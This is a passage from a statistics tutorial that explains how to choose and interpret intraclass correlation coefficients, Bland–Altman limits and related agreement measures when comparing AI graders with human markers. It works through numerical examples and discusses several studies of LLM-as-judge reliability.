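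ICC(1,1) can also be far too high. Suppose several lecturers each mark their own pile of exams twice. A harsh lecturer lowers both marks of every exam in the pile, so ICC(1,1) counts harshness as a difference between exams. If lecturers varied as much as Shrout and Fleiss's judges, ICC(1,1) would be at least 0.88, even though two of those judges rating the same target agree far less closely.

### ICC(2,1) and the severity offset

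If the same raters score every item and their average levels matter, the right form is ICC(2,1), which measures absolute agreement:

ICC(2,1) = (MSB − MSE) / (MSB + (k − 1) × MSE + k × (MSR − MSE) / n)

MSE is the residual mean square, MSR is the mean square between raters, and n is the number of items. The formula differs from that for ICC(3,1) only in its last term, which adds the differences between raters' averages to the denominator.

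For the four judges, the last term is 4 × (32.49 − 1.02) / 6, or 20.98. ICC(2,1) is therefore 10.22 / 35.28 = 0.29, compared with 10.22 / 14.30 = 0.71 for ICC(3,1). The variance between the judges' levels is about 5.2, twice the 2.6 between the targets, so a rating depends more on the judge than on the target.

For the human and the AI, MSB is 9.93, MSE is 0.20 and MSR is 12.00. The last term is 2 × 11.80 / 6 = 3.93, so

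ICC(2,1) = 9.73 / (9.93 + 0.20 + 3.93) = 0.69

The gap between 0.96 and 0.69 comes entirely from the severity offset of 2 points. With two raters, the variance between them is roughly half the square of the offset, so doubling the offset quadruples the amount it adds to the denominator. The next table shows what would happen if only the offset between the human and the AI changed.

| Severity offset | ICC(2,1) | ICC(3,1) |
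|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 points | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1 point | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 2 points | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 3 points | 0.51 | 0.96 |
| 4 points | 0.37 | 0.96 |

When two raters' averages match exactly, ICC(2,1) is slightly higher than ICC(3,1). Noise alone usually makes the averages differ a little, so the ICC(2,1) formula subtracts the difference expected from noise. With no observed difference, the estimated variance between raters is slightly negative, which makes the denominator smaller.

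ICC(2,1) also depends on how much the answers differ. The six answers have a typical spread of 2.2 points. The same 2-point offset would give an ICC(2,1) of 0.32 if the spread were 1 point, and 0.88 if it were 4 points. So we can't work out from ICC(2,1) alone how many points an AI would take off a student's score.

### Bland–Altman limits

Bland and Altman's method gives the disagreement in points. For each answer, we subtract one rater's deduction from the other's. The average of these differences is the severity offset, and the 95% limits of agreement are

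mean difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

The AI deducts 2, 2, 1, 3, 2 and 2 points more than the human. The mean difference is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.63, so the limits of agreement are about 0.8 and 3.2. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the AI will deduct between 0.8 and 3.2 points more than the human on about 95% of answers. Six answers are too few to fix the limits precisely, but an examiner can use them to estimate how many more marks a student is likely to lose with the AI, which isn't possible from 0.69 and 0.96 alone.

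The limits also separate the offset, which ICC(3,1) ignores, from the residual noise. Their midpoint is the offset, and their width depends only on the noise. If we subtract 2 points from each of the AI's deductions, the limits become −1.2 and 1.2, which is the range of disagreement that a simple correction can't remove.

A Bland–Altman plot shows the difference between each pair of ratings against their average, which helps to check whether the offset is constant. Suppose an AI deducts twice as many points as the human. The points on the plot then slope upwards, because the AI deducts nothing extra from a perfect answer but 6 extra points when the human deducts 6. The limits of agreement are −1.6 and 6.9. If the average difference were subtracted, the AI would still be too harsh on weak answers and would become too lenient on strong ones.

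### The dispute over consistency

Statisticians have disagreed about whether consistency counts as reliability. According to Shrout and Fleiss, Bartko advised in 1976 that consistency among raters never counts, and wanted to restrict the term "reliability" to agreement. Algina objected in 1978 that generalizability theory, a framework for studying sources of measurement error, includes the case of fixed raters. Bartko restated the earlier position the same year without directly answering this objection.

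Shrout and Fleiss side with Algina and call Bartko's blanket restriction unwarranted and potentially misleading. Their example is a study in which one judge rates everyone and the researcher correlates those ratings with another variable. If the judge is 2 points too harsh with everyone, the correlation doesn't change. Noise in the ratings does weaken it, and researchers usually correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability. Suppose the observed correlation is 0.40 and the judge is as reliable as those in Shrout and Fleiss's numerical example. ICC(3,1) gives a corrected correlation of 0.47. ICC(2,1) would give 0.74, because it counts harmless differences in level between judges as noise.

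Bartko also argued that the consistency form isn't strictly an intraclass correlation, because its denominator leaves out part of the total variance. Shrout and Fleiss avoid this problem by defining the ICC as the correlation between two measurements of the same target. If the judges are fixed, their levels are constants and add nothing to the variance.

The two pairs of raters in the earlier AgreeStat example best support Bartko's position. These are their scores for the six subjects.

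| Subject | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant pair, rater 1 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 6 |
| Distant pair, rater 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Close pair, rater 1 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| Close pair, rater 2 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 7 |

Most people would say that the close pair agrees better, but ICC(3,1) is higher for the distant pair.

| | Distant pair | Close pair |
|---|---|---|
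| Mean difference | 5.2 | 0.2 |
| Bland–Altman limits | 4.4 to 6.0 | −2.4 to 2.8 |
| ICC(3,1) | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| ICC(2,1) | 0.17 | 0.72 |

AgreeStat concludes that ICC(3,1) measures agreement only if no rater is systematically harsher than another. That is true, but the example also supports measuring consistency, because the distant pair are the better raters for anyone who can apply a correction. If we subtract 5 points from the first rater's scores in that pair, the two raters match on five subjects and differ by one point on the sixth. The close pair never give the same score, and adding or subtracting a constant would not bring them much closer.

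Shrout and Fleiss are therefore right that consistency is sometimes the proper measure. For marking, however, Bartko's rule is the safer default, because students usually receive the points a rater gives them, with no correction for the offset.

### Checking for an offset and reporting both forms

Liljequist and colleagues advise researchers to calculate all the single-rater forms of the ICC and compare them, instead of choosing one in advance. If the values are within a few per cent of each other, there is probably little or no offset between the raters. If ICC(3,1) is clearly higher than ICC(2,1), the raters' levels probably differ, and the researchers should report both values with their confidence intervals.

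Their example of the first situation comes from physiotherapy, where the "raters" were three days on which researchers measured the back muscles of ten people. ICC(1,1), ICC(2,1) and ICC(3,1) were 0.71, 0.71 and 0.72. Because these values are nearly equal, the days didn't differ much on average, and the measurements were too noisy for diagnosis.

Reporting both forms is useful because ICC(2,1) describes the ratings as they are, while ICC(3,1), according to Liljequist and colleagues, estimates what the ICC would be if we removed the offset. They warn that ICC(3,1) can make ratings seem more reliable than they are unless researchers clearly label it as a consistency ICC.

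A significance test can help decide whether an offset is real. Liljequist and colleagues use the ratio MSR / MSE, which is about 1 if the raters' levels don't differ. For the human and the AI it is 12.00 / 0.20 = 60, and a ratio that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand samples. But the offset's size in points matters more than its significance, because even a trivial offset can be significant with many items, and a serious one may not be with few.

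AgreeStat recommends a different check before using ICC(3,1) to measure agreement. For two raters, it suggests the Mann–Whitney test, which compares two sets of numbers by their ranks. This is a poor choice for paired ratings because it treats the human's and the AI's deductions as if they came from unrelated sets of answers, so the large differences between answers hide the offset between the raters. On the six answers, the test gives a p-value of about 0.2, so it would miss an offset that appears on every answer.

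### Why a few raters say little about others

Researchers often use ICC(2,1) to generalise from the raters in a study to others who could do the same job, but this takes more than two or three raters. For the six answers, Shrout and Fleiss's approximate method gives a 95% confidence interval for ICC(2,1) from about zero to 0.96, compared with 0.75 to 0.99 for ICC(3,1). Marking a thousand answers would hardly narrow the ICC(2,1) interval, because two raters are still too few to show how much raters in general differ in harshness.

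Liljequist and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary groups of three raters from the same population. The raters' offsets from the true scores are 1, 6 and −1 in one group and 10, 6 and −10 in the other, which is unlikely but possible. ICC(3,1) is 0.80 for both groups, but ICC(2,1) is about 0.73 for the first and 0.42 for the second. Each ICC(2,1) value describes its own group well, but neither reliably predicts agreement in a third group.

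A university that plans to use one particular AI model avoids half of this problem, because no other model's harshness matters. But that model's scores could still be offset by 2 points from one lecturer's scores and by 1 point from another's.

### Two grading studies that chose differently

In their study of Linux exams, Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues used ICC(2,1) to compare the three instructors with each other and ICC(3,1) to compare each AI model with the human consensus.

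Treating the models as fixed raters isn't enough to justify ignoring an offset, because we can calculate absolute agreement for fixed raters with the same formula as for random ones. The study's stronger argument is that calibration can correct an offset. If a model grades every student 0.3 points below the human consensus, the examiner can add 0.3 points to every grade, but there is no such easy fix if the model puts the students in the wrong order. The study also measured the offset separately with a Bland–Altman analysis, which makes ICC(3,1) much less risky than it would be alone. For the best model the offset was only −0.014 points, so ICC(2,1) would probably have been nearly the same.

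The calibration argument works only if someone makes the correction and the offset stays the same. The 2-point offset in the six-answer example has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3 to 2.7 points, so the correction could be wrong by more than half a point. Subtracting 2 points also makes no sense when the AI deducted only 1 from an answer. A new version of the model or a change to its instructions may also alter the offset. The best test is to estimate the correction on one set of answers, apply it to another, and calculate ICC(2,1) on the second set.

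Lin (2026) took the opposite view in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*. Lin's software turns exams into benchmarks for AI models. A powerful model extracts the questions and marking rubrics once, and cheaper models then grade the answers. To test whether the cheaper graders were interchangeable, Lin ran GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 at three levels of reasoning effort each. These six configurations answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and graded all the answers.

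Lin chose ICC(2,1) because a benchmark needs its judges to give the same score, not just the same ranking. That is the right choice if different users may pick different judges, because a model tested with a lenient judge would look better than an equally good model tested with a harsh one.

ICC(2,1) for the six judges was 0.922. ICC(3,1) would have been almost the same, because the judges were about equally strict. When Lin averaged each judge's three gradings, differences between answers accounted for 95.6% of the variance in scores, and differences in how strict the judges were accounted for only 0.2%. Dropping that 0.2%, as ICC(3,1) does, raises the ICC by about 0.002. Although the two studies differ on which form is right, the choice probably made little difference to their main results.

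ICC(2,1) can also miss an offset that all the raters share. Lin removed the rubrics and official answers from twelve of the questions and had the same judges grade the answers again. Average scores rose by 0.074 of full marks, and ICC(2,1) fell from 0.888 with only the official answers to 0.628 without them. Greater leniency did not cause that fall, because ICC(2,1) stays the same when every judge becomes equally more lenient. To check the level of the scores, Lin also had the judges grade blank answer sheets and the official answers. With the full rubric, the blank sheets always scored zero and the official answers averaged 99% of full marks.

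### When each form is right

Consistency is enough if the same rater marks everyone and only the order or the differences between students matter. In the six-answer example, the AI gives two pairs of answers equal deductions but never reverses the human's order. It would award a single prize to the same student as the human would. It would also work for comparing two teaching methods, provided it marked both groups, because the offset cancels when we subtract one group's average from the other's.

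A fixed pass mark requires absolute agreement. Suppose the six answers come from six students, who each fail if they lose more than 4 of the 10 points. The human fails one student and the AI fails three. Even small offsets matter when many students are close to the pass mark. In the Linux exam, the most lenient instructor graded about 0.2 points out of 10 higher on average than the other two, and failed 39.1% of students, compared with 43.7% and 44.8%.

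Sharing the work between raters also requires absolute agreement, even if only the ranking matters. If the human marks half the students and the AI marks the other half, the AI's students are all at a 2-point disadvantage. Shrout and Fleiss make the same distinction for research in which several judges each rate their own sample. ICC(2,1) is right if the researcher combines all the ratings, and ICC(3,1) is right if the researcher analyses each judge's ratings separately and then pools the results. If the two values differ greatly, the researcher may have to analyse the judges separately, although this is less convenient and uses up degrees of freedom.

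| Use of the marks | Form |
|---|---|
| One rater marks everyone, and the best answer wins a prize | ICC(3,1) |
| One rater marks both groups in an experiment | ICC(3,1) |
| Someone corrects the AI's offset before students get their marks | ICC(3,1) in the pilot, ICC(2,1) after correction |
| Students pass or fail at a fixed mark | ICC(2,1) |
| The human and the AI each mark some of the students | ICC(2,1) |
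| Users of a benchmark choose their own AI judge | ICC(2,1) |
| Different raters, picked at random, mark each answer | ICC(1,1) |

### A consistency ICC with rotating raters

Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, studied how well AI models interpret remarks from interviews with mathematics teachers. Four people rated 60 interpretations by five models on a scale from 1 to 5. A rotating group of three rated each interpretation, so each person rated 45. Han, Shin and colleagues report ICC(3,1) values of 0.49 to 0.55 and ICC(3,k) values of 0.74 to 0.78, and say they chose ICC(3,k) because of the rotation.

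Rotation is a reason not to use ICC(3,k). It leaves out differences in harshness because they cancel when the same people rate everything, but here they don't cancel. Suppose one evaluator scores everything a point lower than the other three. That person lowers the average of 45 interpretations by a third of a point and leaves the other 15 unchanged, so interpretations of equal quality get different scores.

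Putting the ratings in columns labelled "first", "second" and "third" wouldn't help, because each column would mix several people's ratings, just as the single "human" column mixes those of three teaching assistants.

A third of a point could have mattered in this study, because the top two models, GPT-5.1 and Qwen 3, had average human scores of 4.05 and 3.94. Unless every model got a similar mix of evaluators, a harsh evaluator could have changed which of them ranked first. The one-way form of the ICC would have been safer, because it counts harshness as error. A statistical model that estimates each evaluator's harshness would have been better still, and it is possible to fit one because the evaluators rated some of the same items.

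### An absolute-agreement ICC where severity cancels

In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked 148 teams of three people to design products and varied when the teams could use an AI assistant. Four experts rated the creativity of every proposal. Their average scores were 3.05, 4.19, 5.10 and 5.36, so the most lenient expert scored proposals 2.3 points higher on average than the harshest.

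Absolute agreement was about 0.17 for a single expert, measured by ICC(2,1), and 0.44 for the average of all four, measured by ICC(2,k). The study's main question was whether teams did better with the assistant while they were searching for ideas or later, while they were choosing among them. Consistency is the relevant measure for this comparison because every expert rated every team, so a harsh expert lowered both groups' averages equally, as Huang and colleagues point out.

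In the study's variance estimates, differences between teams and between proposals have a combined variance of 0.29, the experts' levels have a variance of 1.09, and the residual is 0.63. This gives a rough consistency of 0.29 / (0.29 + 0.63), or 0.32, for one expert. Averaging four experts cuts the residual to a quarter and raises consistency to about 0.65. The experts still disagreed a good deal about which proposals were creative, but their ratings were more useful for this comparison than a reader would conclude from the 0.44.

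Teams with early access scored 0.36 points higher than teams with late access, and all four experts rated the early group higher on average. That difference is less than a sixth of the gap between the harshest and most lenient experts. If each expert had rated different teams, differences in harshness could easily have hidden the effect or produced a false one. ICC(1,1) or ICC(2,1) would then have been the right measure, and the low values would have correctly reflected this problem.

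### Names in papers and software

Shrout and Fleiss's numbers can be confusing because they combine two choices. Their "2" means random raters and absolute agreement, and their "3" means fixed raters and consistency. McGraw and Wong's names separate the two choices, using A for absolute agreement and C for consistency, which is why Liljequist and colleagues prefer them.

| Shrout and Fleiss | McGraw and Wong | Settings in SPSS |
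|---|---|---|
| ICC(1,1) | ICC(1) | One-way random |
| ICC(2,1) | ICC(A,1) | Two-way random or two-way mixed, absolute agreement |
| ICC(3,1) | ICC(C,1) | Two-way random or two-way mixed, consistency |

The psych package for R prints the same three as ICC1, ICC2 and ICC3. All these names are for single-rater values.

SPSS offers both consistency and absolute agreement under "two-way mixed", so if a paper reports only "a two-way mixed ICC of 0.96", it could be either. For the six answers, selecting "two-way mixed" with "absolute agreement" gives 0.69, which someone might report as ICC(3,1) because the raters were fixed.

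## What happens to the ICC when most deductions are zero

Every form of the ICC compares the differences between answers with the disagreement between raters, so the same two raters can have a high ICC on one exam and a low one on another. Suppose the error variance is 1 on both exams, so the typical noise in a single deduction is 1 point. If the variance between answers is 9 on the first exam, the ICC is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.90. If the second exam is easier and the variance between answers is only 1, the ICC is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50.

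In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small AI judges scored responses to 29 questions 50 times each. Differences between questions accounted for 55.3% of the variance in scores, and random variation between runs for the other 44.7%. With the same noise, differences between questions would have accounted for 24% of the variance if the responses had been half as far apart in quality, and 83% if they had been twice as far apart. In *Sample size matters when estimating test–retest reliability of behaviour*, which simulated samples of people taking behavioural tests, the ICC likewise rose strongly with the differences between people and fell strongly with the error.

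When nearly every answer gets full marks, the scores vary very little. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), two AI judges scored 26 answers from two systems that look up information in research papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave one system's answers close to 10 out of 10 on all four criteria, while GPT-5.4's scores ranged from 6 to 9. On the most holistic criterion, the judges' rankings of the answers were almost unrelated. Gemini's scores varied too little to rank the answers, so the weak relationship doesn't show that the judges had opposite standards. But Gemini's high scores can't be the whole explanation, because the judges agreed better on the most concretely defined criterion, where its scores were just as high.

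### How one answer moves the ICC from −0.05 to 0.99

Two raters mark 20 answers. Rater A deducts one point from the first answer, rater B deducts one point from the second, and neither deducts anything else. They agree on 18 of the 20 answers, or 90%, and S for "deducted or not" is 0.80. The variance of each rater's deductions is 0.05 and their covariance is −0.0026, so

ICC(3,1) = 2 × (−0.0026) / (0.05 + 0.05) = −0.05

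Cohen's kappa is also −0.05. *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions* applies the ICC to ratings coded as 0 and 1. For such ratings, ICC(3,1) equals kappa when both raters deduct equally often, so it is then as sensitive to prevalence as kappa is.

If we add a terrible answer from which both raters deduct 10 points, they agree on 19 of 21 answers, which is still 90%, and S is 0.81. But the covariance rises to 4.71 and each rater's variance to 4.76, so the ICC is 0.99. The next table shows how the ICC depends on the number of points both raters deduct from the added answer.

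| Points both raters deduct from answer 21 | ICC(3,1) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.99 |

All of these figures are correct. Percent agreement and S both depend on how many decisions match, and one more match hardly changes either. The ICC of −0.05 means that A's deductions on the first 20 answers don't help to predict B's. The ICC of 0.99 means that the raters' disagreements are tiny compared with the gap between the terrible answer and the rest. It doesn't show that the raters agree about small faults, because they never both took one point off the same answer.

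The ICC of 0.99 depends almost entirely on answer 21. If B had deducted only 6 points from it, the ICC would still be 0.87, despite a 4-point disagreement. If B had deducted nothing, the ICC would be −0.01. Recalculating the ICC with each answer left out in turn reveals this kind of dependence. Reporting the mean absolute difference, the average gap between the raters' deductions, also helps. Here it is 0.10 points with or without answer 21.

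### Confidence intervals when most ratings are zero

The F-based 95% interval for the ICC is −0.47 to 0.39 for the first 20 answers and 0.97 to 1.00 for all 21. The intervals don't overlap, although the samples differ by only one answer. The method assumes normal distributions, in which a 10-point deduction among zeros and ones would be almost impossible. It therefore treats all 21 answers as good evidence about the spread, even though one answer accounts for 95% of the between-answer sum of squares.

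Taking the estimate plus or minus two standard errors is no better. *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient* points out that the ICC can't exceed 1, so its estimates have a skewed distribution when the true value is close to 1.

Bootstrapping does not assume normality. We draw 21 answers at random from the 21 in the sample, allowing repeats and keeping both raters' deductions for each, and calculate the ICC. We repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. About 36% of these resamples leave out the terrible answer, and their ICC is zero or negative, or impossible to calculate if no deductions remain. The interval runs from about −0.11 to 1.00, which is too wide to be of much use but correctly reflects how much the ICC depends on one answer.

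The bootstrap can't account for faults that are missing from the sample. If we resample only the first 20 answers, the ICC is never above zero, because no resample includes a shared deduction. Another 20 answers from the same exam might well include one. Resampling also repeats answers, which makes the estimate too low. *Generalized reliability based on distances* explains that two copies of the same item count as different items, so the differences between items look smaller.

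Another option is a statistical model that suits the data better. *Estimation of an inter-rater intra-class correlation coefficient that overcomes common assumption violations* (Bobak, Barr and O'Malley, 2018) describes a Bayesian model that lets the error variance change along the scale. That would suit deductions, since raters may differ by several points on a weak answer but hardly at all on a perfect one. According to the paper, health researchers rarely consider whether their ratings are normally distributed or whether the error variance is constant.

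For counts, such as the number of faults in an answer, *Fiducial Confidence Intervals for Agreement Measures Among Raters* (2025) uses a model based on the Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. This model may still predict too few zeros. Each rater deducted an average of 0.52 points per answer across the 21 answers. A Poisson distribution with that mean would contain 59% zeros, but 90% of the deductions were zero. Models for excess zeros add a separate probability that an answer loses no points, but they need a reasonable number of faulty answers. Only three answers here lost any points, which is too few to estimate the size of deductions well with any model.

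### Separating whether to deduct from how much

A simpler approach is to analyse the two decisions separately. A categorical coefficient measures agreement on whether an answer loses points, and an ICC or a mean absolute difference compares the amounts deducted.

In this example, a human and an AI mark 100 answers. Neither deducts anything from 86 of them, and these are their deductions from the other 14.

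| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| AI | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

On 94% of the answers, the raters agree on whether to deduct points. S is 0.88, kappa is 0.69 and positive agreement is 0.73. The AI missed 4 of the 12 answers from which the human deducted points. On the eight answers where both deducted points, the ICC is 0.98 and the mean absolute difference is half a point. The AI sometimes misses faults, but when it finds one, it deducts about as much as the human.

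The second part would be very misleading on its own. The differences between the raters' deductions on each answer add up to 22 points, and 18 of those points come from answers where only one rater deducted anything. Leaving out these answers also reverses which rater appears harsher. On the eight answers where both deducted points, the AI deducts half a point more on average, but over the whole exam it deducts 38 points and the human deducts 48.

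| Answers included | Number | ICC(3,1) | Mean absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 0.81 | 0.22 points |
| At least one rater deducted | 14 | 0.62 | 1.57 points |
| Both raters deducted | 8 | 0.98 | 0.50 points |

Comparing AI graders on shared deductions alone is also unfair, because each grader is judged on a different set of answers. A grader that finds only the obvious faults might look best, since the size of those deductions may be the easiest to get right. A fairer comparison uses all the answers from which the human deducted points, and counts a missed fault as a deduction of zero. On those 12 answers, this AI's mean absolute difference from the human is 1.67 points.

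*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports its AI judges' average error, as a share of the scale, alongside the ICC. Unlike the ICC, average error doesn't depend on how much the answers differ. But zero deductions can make it look very small, as with the 0.22 points across all 100 answers, so readers also need to know how many answers lost points.

### Single rubric lines and totals

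Most ratings on a single rubric line can be zero even when most answers lose some points. Suppose a rubric lists 20 possible faults, and each occurs independently in 5% of answers. On each line, 95% of the correct deductions are zero, but only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of answers have no faults. The totals vary more smoothly than the deductions on each line, so they fit the ICC's assumptions better.

The ICC may also be higher for totals, depending on whether faults occur together. Suppose every line has an ICC of 0.30 and the same variances. If the faults are unrelated and so are the raters' errors, adding up 20 lines multiplies both the variance between answers and the error variance by 20, and the ICC stays at 0.30. But weak answers often contain several faults. If the correct deductions on any two lines have a correlation of 0.2, the variance between answers grows 96-fold and the ICC for totals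 rises to 0.67. Related errors can lower the ICC for totals. For example, a rater who is put off by messy handwriting may deduct too much on several lines of the same answer.

A good ICC for totals therefore supports using the grader for final marks, but not necessarily for feedback on individual faults. Pooling the deductions from every line into a single ICC doesn't help either, because faults that carry different deductions can inflate it, just as questions with different full marks can.

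### Balanced and natural samples

When faults are rare, researchers can choose a validation sample with more weak answers than usual. Two 2026 studies did something like this and drew opposite conclusions about its effect.

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested how well AI models preserve the meaning of English sentences when translating them into another language and back. Three AI judges scored the results from 1 to 5. Because most translations score near the top, the comparison with human annotators used 300 translations, 75 from each of four score bands. *M-GATE* describes this as a more stringent test than scoring in normal use.

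In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) compared AI models' descriptions of themselves with their behaviour. People rated 300 of the models' responses, chosen to cover the low, middle and high thirds of the AI judges' scores. Contreras warns that choosing responses this way widened the range of scores, which raises the agreement between people and judges.

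Both can be right because they describe different kinds of measure. M-GATE reports agreement between its AI judges on the balanced sample and on the full set of translations. One of its measures is Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected if the same ratings were paired at random. Like the ICC, alpha tends to rise with the spread of the scores.

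| Agreement between AI judges | Balanced sample | Full set |
|---|---|---|
| Within one point | 92% | 95% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.82 | 0.77 |

High within-one agreement is harder to reach on the balanced sample, because it contains fewer of the near-perfect translations on which judges seldom differ, but a high alpha is easier to reach because the scores are more spread out. The comparison with the full set is only approximate, because the full-set figures are averages over languages and leave out the large differences in quality between languages.

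Spread has a much stronger effect within a single band. For translations with an average judge score from 3 up to 4, the judges were within one point of each other 85% of the time, but alpha was −0.26. Selecting translations by the judges' own average lowers alpha further, because if three scores have to average between 3 and 4, a high score from one judge requires lower scores from the others. Burkert and colleagues therefore treat within-one agreement as the more interpretable measure inside a band.

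Contreras's sample may have inflated agreement less than the warning suggests. Each third contains the same number of responses by definition, so sampling equally from each roughly preserves the natural mix of scores, unless many are tied. For guardedness, meaning how cautious a model is, the correlation between people and judges across the 25 models was 0.78 on this sample and 0.63 when the judges' averages covered all 2,500 responses. But for the 0.78 figure, people and judges had rated the same responses, which would raise the correlation regardless of the range of scores.

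A balanced sample contains enough faults to test whether a grader can recognise them and judge how serious they are, but a natural sample better predicts how often the grader will match a human on a real exam.

### Reweighting a balanced sample

A balanced sample can serve both purposes if we know how common each band is in normal use. For percent agreement, we multiply the agreement in each band by that band's natural share and add up the results. The AI judges in M-GATE were within one point of each other on 96%, 88%, 85% and 99% of translations, from the lowest band to the highest. If the natural shares were 5%, 10%, 15% and 70%, overall agreement would be

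0.05 × 96% + 0.10 × 88% + 0.15 × 85% + 0.70 × 99% = 96%

That is close to the 95% measured on the full set. The human annotators' within-one agreement would rise from 79% to 86% with the same weights.

We can't average the ICC in this way, because part of the spread comes from differences between the bands. Instead, we reweight the two variances and then calculate the ICC. With two groups of answers, one of which makes up a share p of the total,

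variance between answers = weighted average of the variances within the groups + p(1 − p) × (difference between the groups' means)²

Suppose only 10% of an exam's answers are faulty, but a sample from it is half clean answers and half faulty. The clean answers lose 0.2 points on average through stray deductions. They don't really differ in quality, and their error variance is 0.2. The faulty answers lose 4.2 points on average, with a variance of 4 between them and an error variance of 1.

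| | Balanced sample | Natural mix |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between answers | 0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × 16 = 6 | 0.1 × 4 + 0.09 × 16 = 1.84 |
| Error variance | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.60 | 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28 |
| ICC | 0.91 | 0.87 |

The ICC falls only slightly because the raters are also more consistent on clean answers. If the error variance were 1 in both groups, the ICC would fall from 0.86 to 0.65. *Putting the individual into reliability* argues that reliability needn't be the same for all people or situations, so it's safer to estimate the error separately in each band. Keeping the balanced sample's error variance of 0.60 and changing only the spread would give an ICC of 0.75 instead of 0.87.

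Reweighting makes some estimates less precise, because a few answers may represent many. Suppose an AI deducts points from 200 of 10,000 answers, and a lecturer checks 50 of those 200 and 50 of the other 9,800. The lecturer confirms 45 of the deductions and finds one missed fault. In the sample, the AI found 45 of the 46 faulty answers, or 98%. But each confirmed deduction represents 4 answers on the exam, while the missed fault represents 196. For the whole exam, the estimate is that the AI found 180 faulty answers and missed 196, so it found 48% of them.

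This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on a single missed fault. The 95% interval for a rate of 1 in 50 runs from about 0.05% to 10.6%, so the AI could have found anywhere from 15% to 97% of the faulty answers. To narrow that range, the lecturer would need to check several hundred of the answers to which the AI gave full marks. Checking more of the AI's deductions would hardly help.

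## Comparing AI-to-human with human-to-human agreement

Suppose two humans and an AI model deduct points from the same ten answers.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Human 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 7 |

The next table compares them in pairs. Percent agreement and S are for whether each rater deducted anything.

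| Pair | Percent agreement | Bennett's S | ICC(3,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human 1 and human 2 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| AI and human 1 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| AI and human 2 | 70% | 0.40 | 0.96 |

The AI agrees with each human better than the humans agree with each other when agreement is measured by the ICC, but worse when it is measured by S. On the five weakest answers, the AI's deduction always matches one of the humans' or falls between them, which keeps the ICC high. But the AI misses the one-point faults that both humans found in answers 4 and 5, which lowers S. Anyone who calculated only one coefficient would have missed either the AI's accuracy on the weakest answers or its failure to catch small faults.

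### What has to be the same

The human-to-human and AI-to-human ICCs should be calculated from the same answers, because the ICC depends on how much the answers vary in quality. If lecturers double-mark only borderline exams but test the AI on the whole range, the AI will get a higher ICC than they do even if it is no more consistent. Both comparisons should also use the same marking scale and the same form of the ICC. If the human-to-human figure is an ICC(2,1) and the AI-to-human figure is an ICC(3,1), differences in harshness will lower only the human-to-human figure.

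Raters should also work independently and not revise their marks after seeing each other's. In the study of Claude Code, AlGhamdi marked the papers without seeing the AI's grades, then compared the two sets and re-examined differences of half a mark or more. This changed 11 human grades and 7 AI grades on the 20 papers used to measure agreement. Eight of the human grades went up to match the AI's, which made the AI look less generous by an average of at least 0.2 marks per paper.

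AlGhamdi changed no grades on the 15 papers that the AI marked twice. On those, the AI's first-run marks differed from the human's by 1.45 on average, compared with 0.85 on the 20 revised papers. The two sets contain different papers, so the revisions may explain only part of the gap. Still, agreement should be calculated from the original marks, even if students later receive corrected ones.

Raters also need the same information. In the Linux exam that Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues studied, some tasks built on earlier ones. The AI models graded each answer separately, so they sometimes penalised a student for using a file name that differed from the reference solution, even though the student had correctly created that file in an earlier task. Some of their disagreement with the instructors therefore came from not seeing the earlier answers.

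### Why a consensus flatters the AI

Many studies compare the AI with the average of several human marks. The average is less noisy than a single mark because the humans' errors partly cancel out, so it is easier to agree with.

Suppose the variance between answers is 1, every rater's error variance is 1, and the errors are independent. Each rater's marks then have a variance of 2, and the covariance between any two raters is 1. For two humans,

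ICC(3,1) = 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.50

Averaging the two humans halves their error variance, so the average has a total variance of 1.5. For an AI exactly as noisy as one human,

ICC(3,1) with the average = 2 × 1 / (2 + 1.5) = 0.57

The AI appears to beat the humans without being any better. It could even have an error variance of 1.5, half as much again as a human's, and still score 0.50. With m humans, the general formula is

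ICC with the average = 2V / (2V + AI error variance + human error variance / m)

where V is the variance between answers. The next table gives the expected ICC for an AI that is as noisy as one human.

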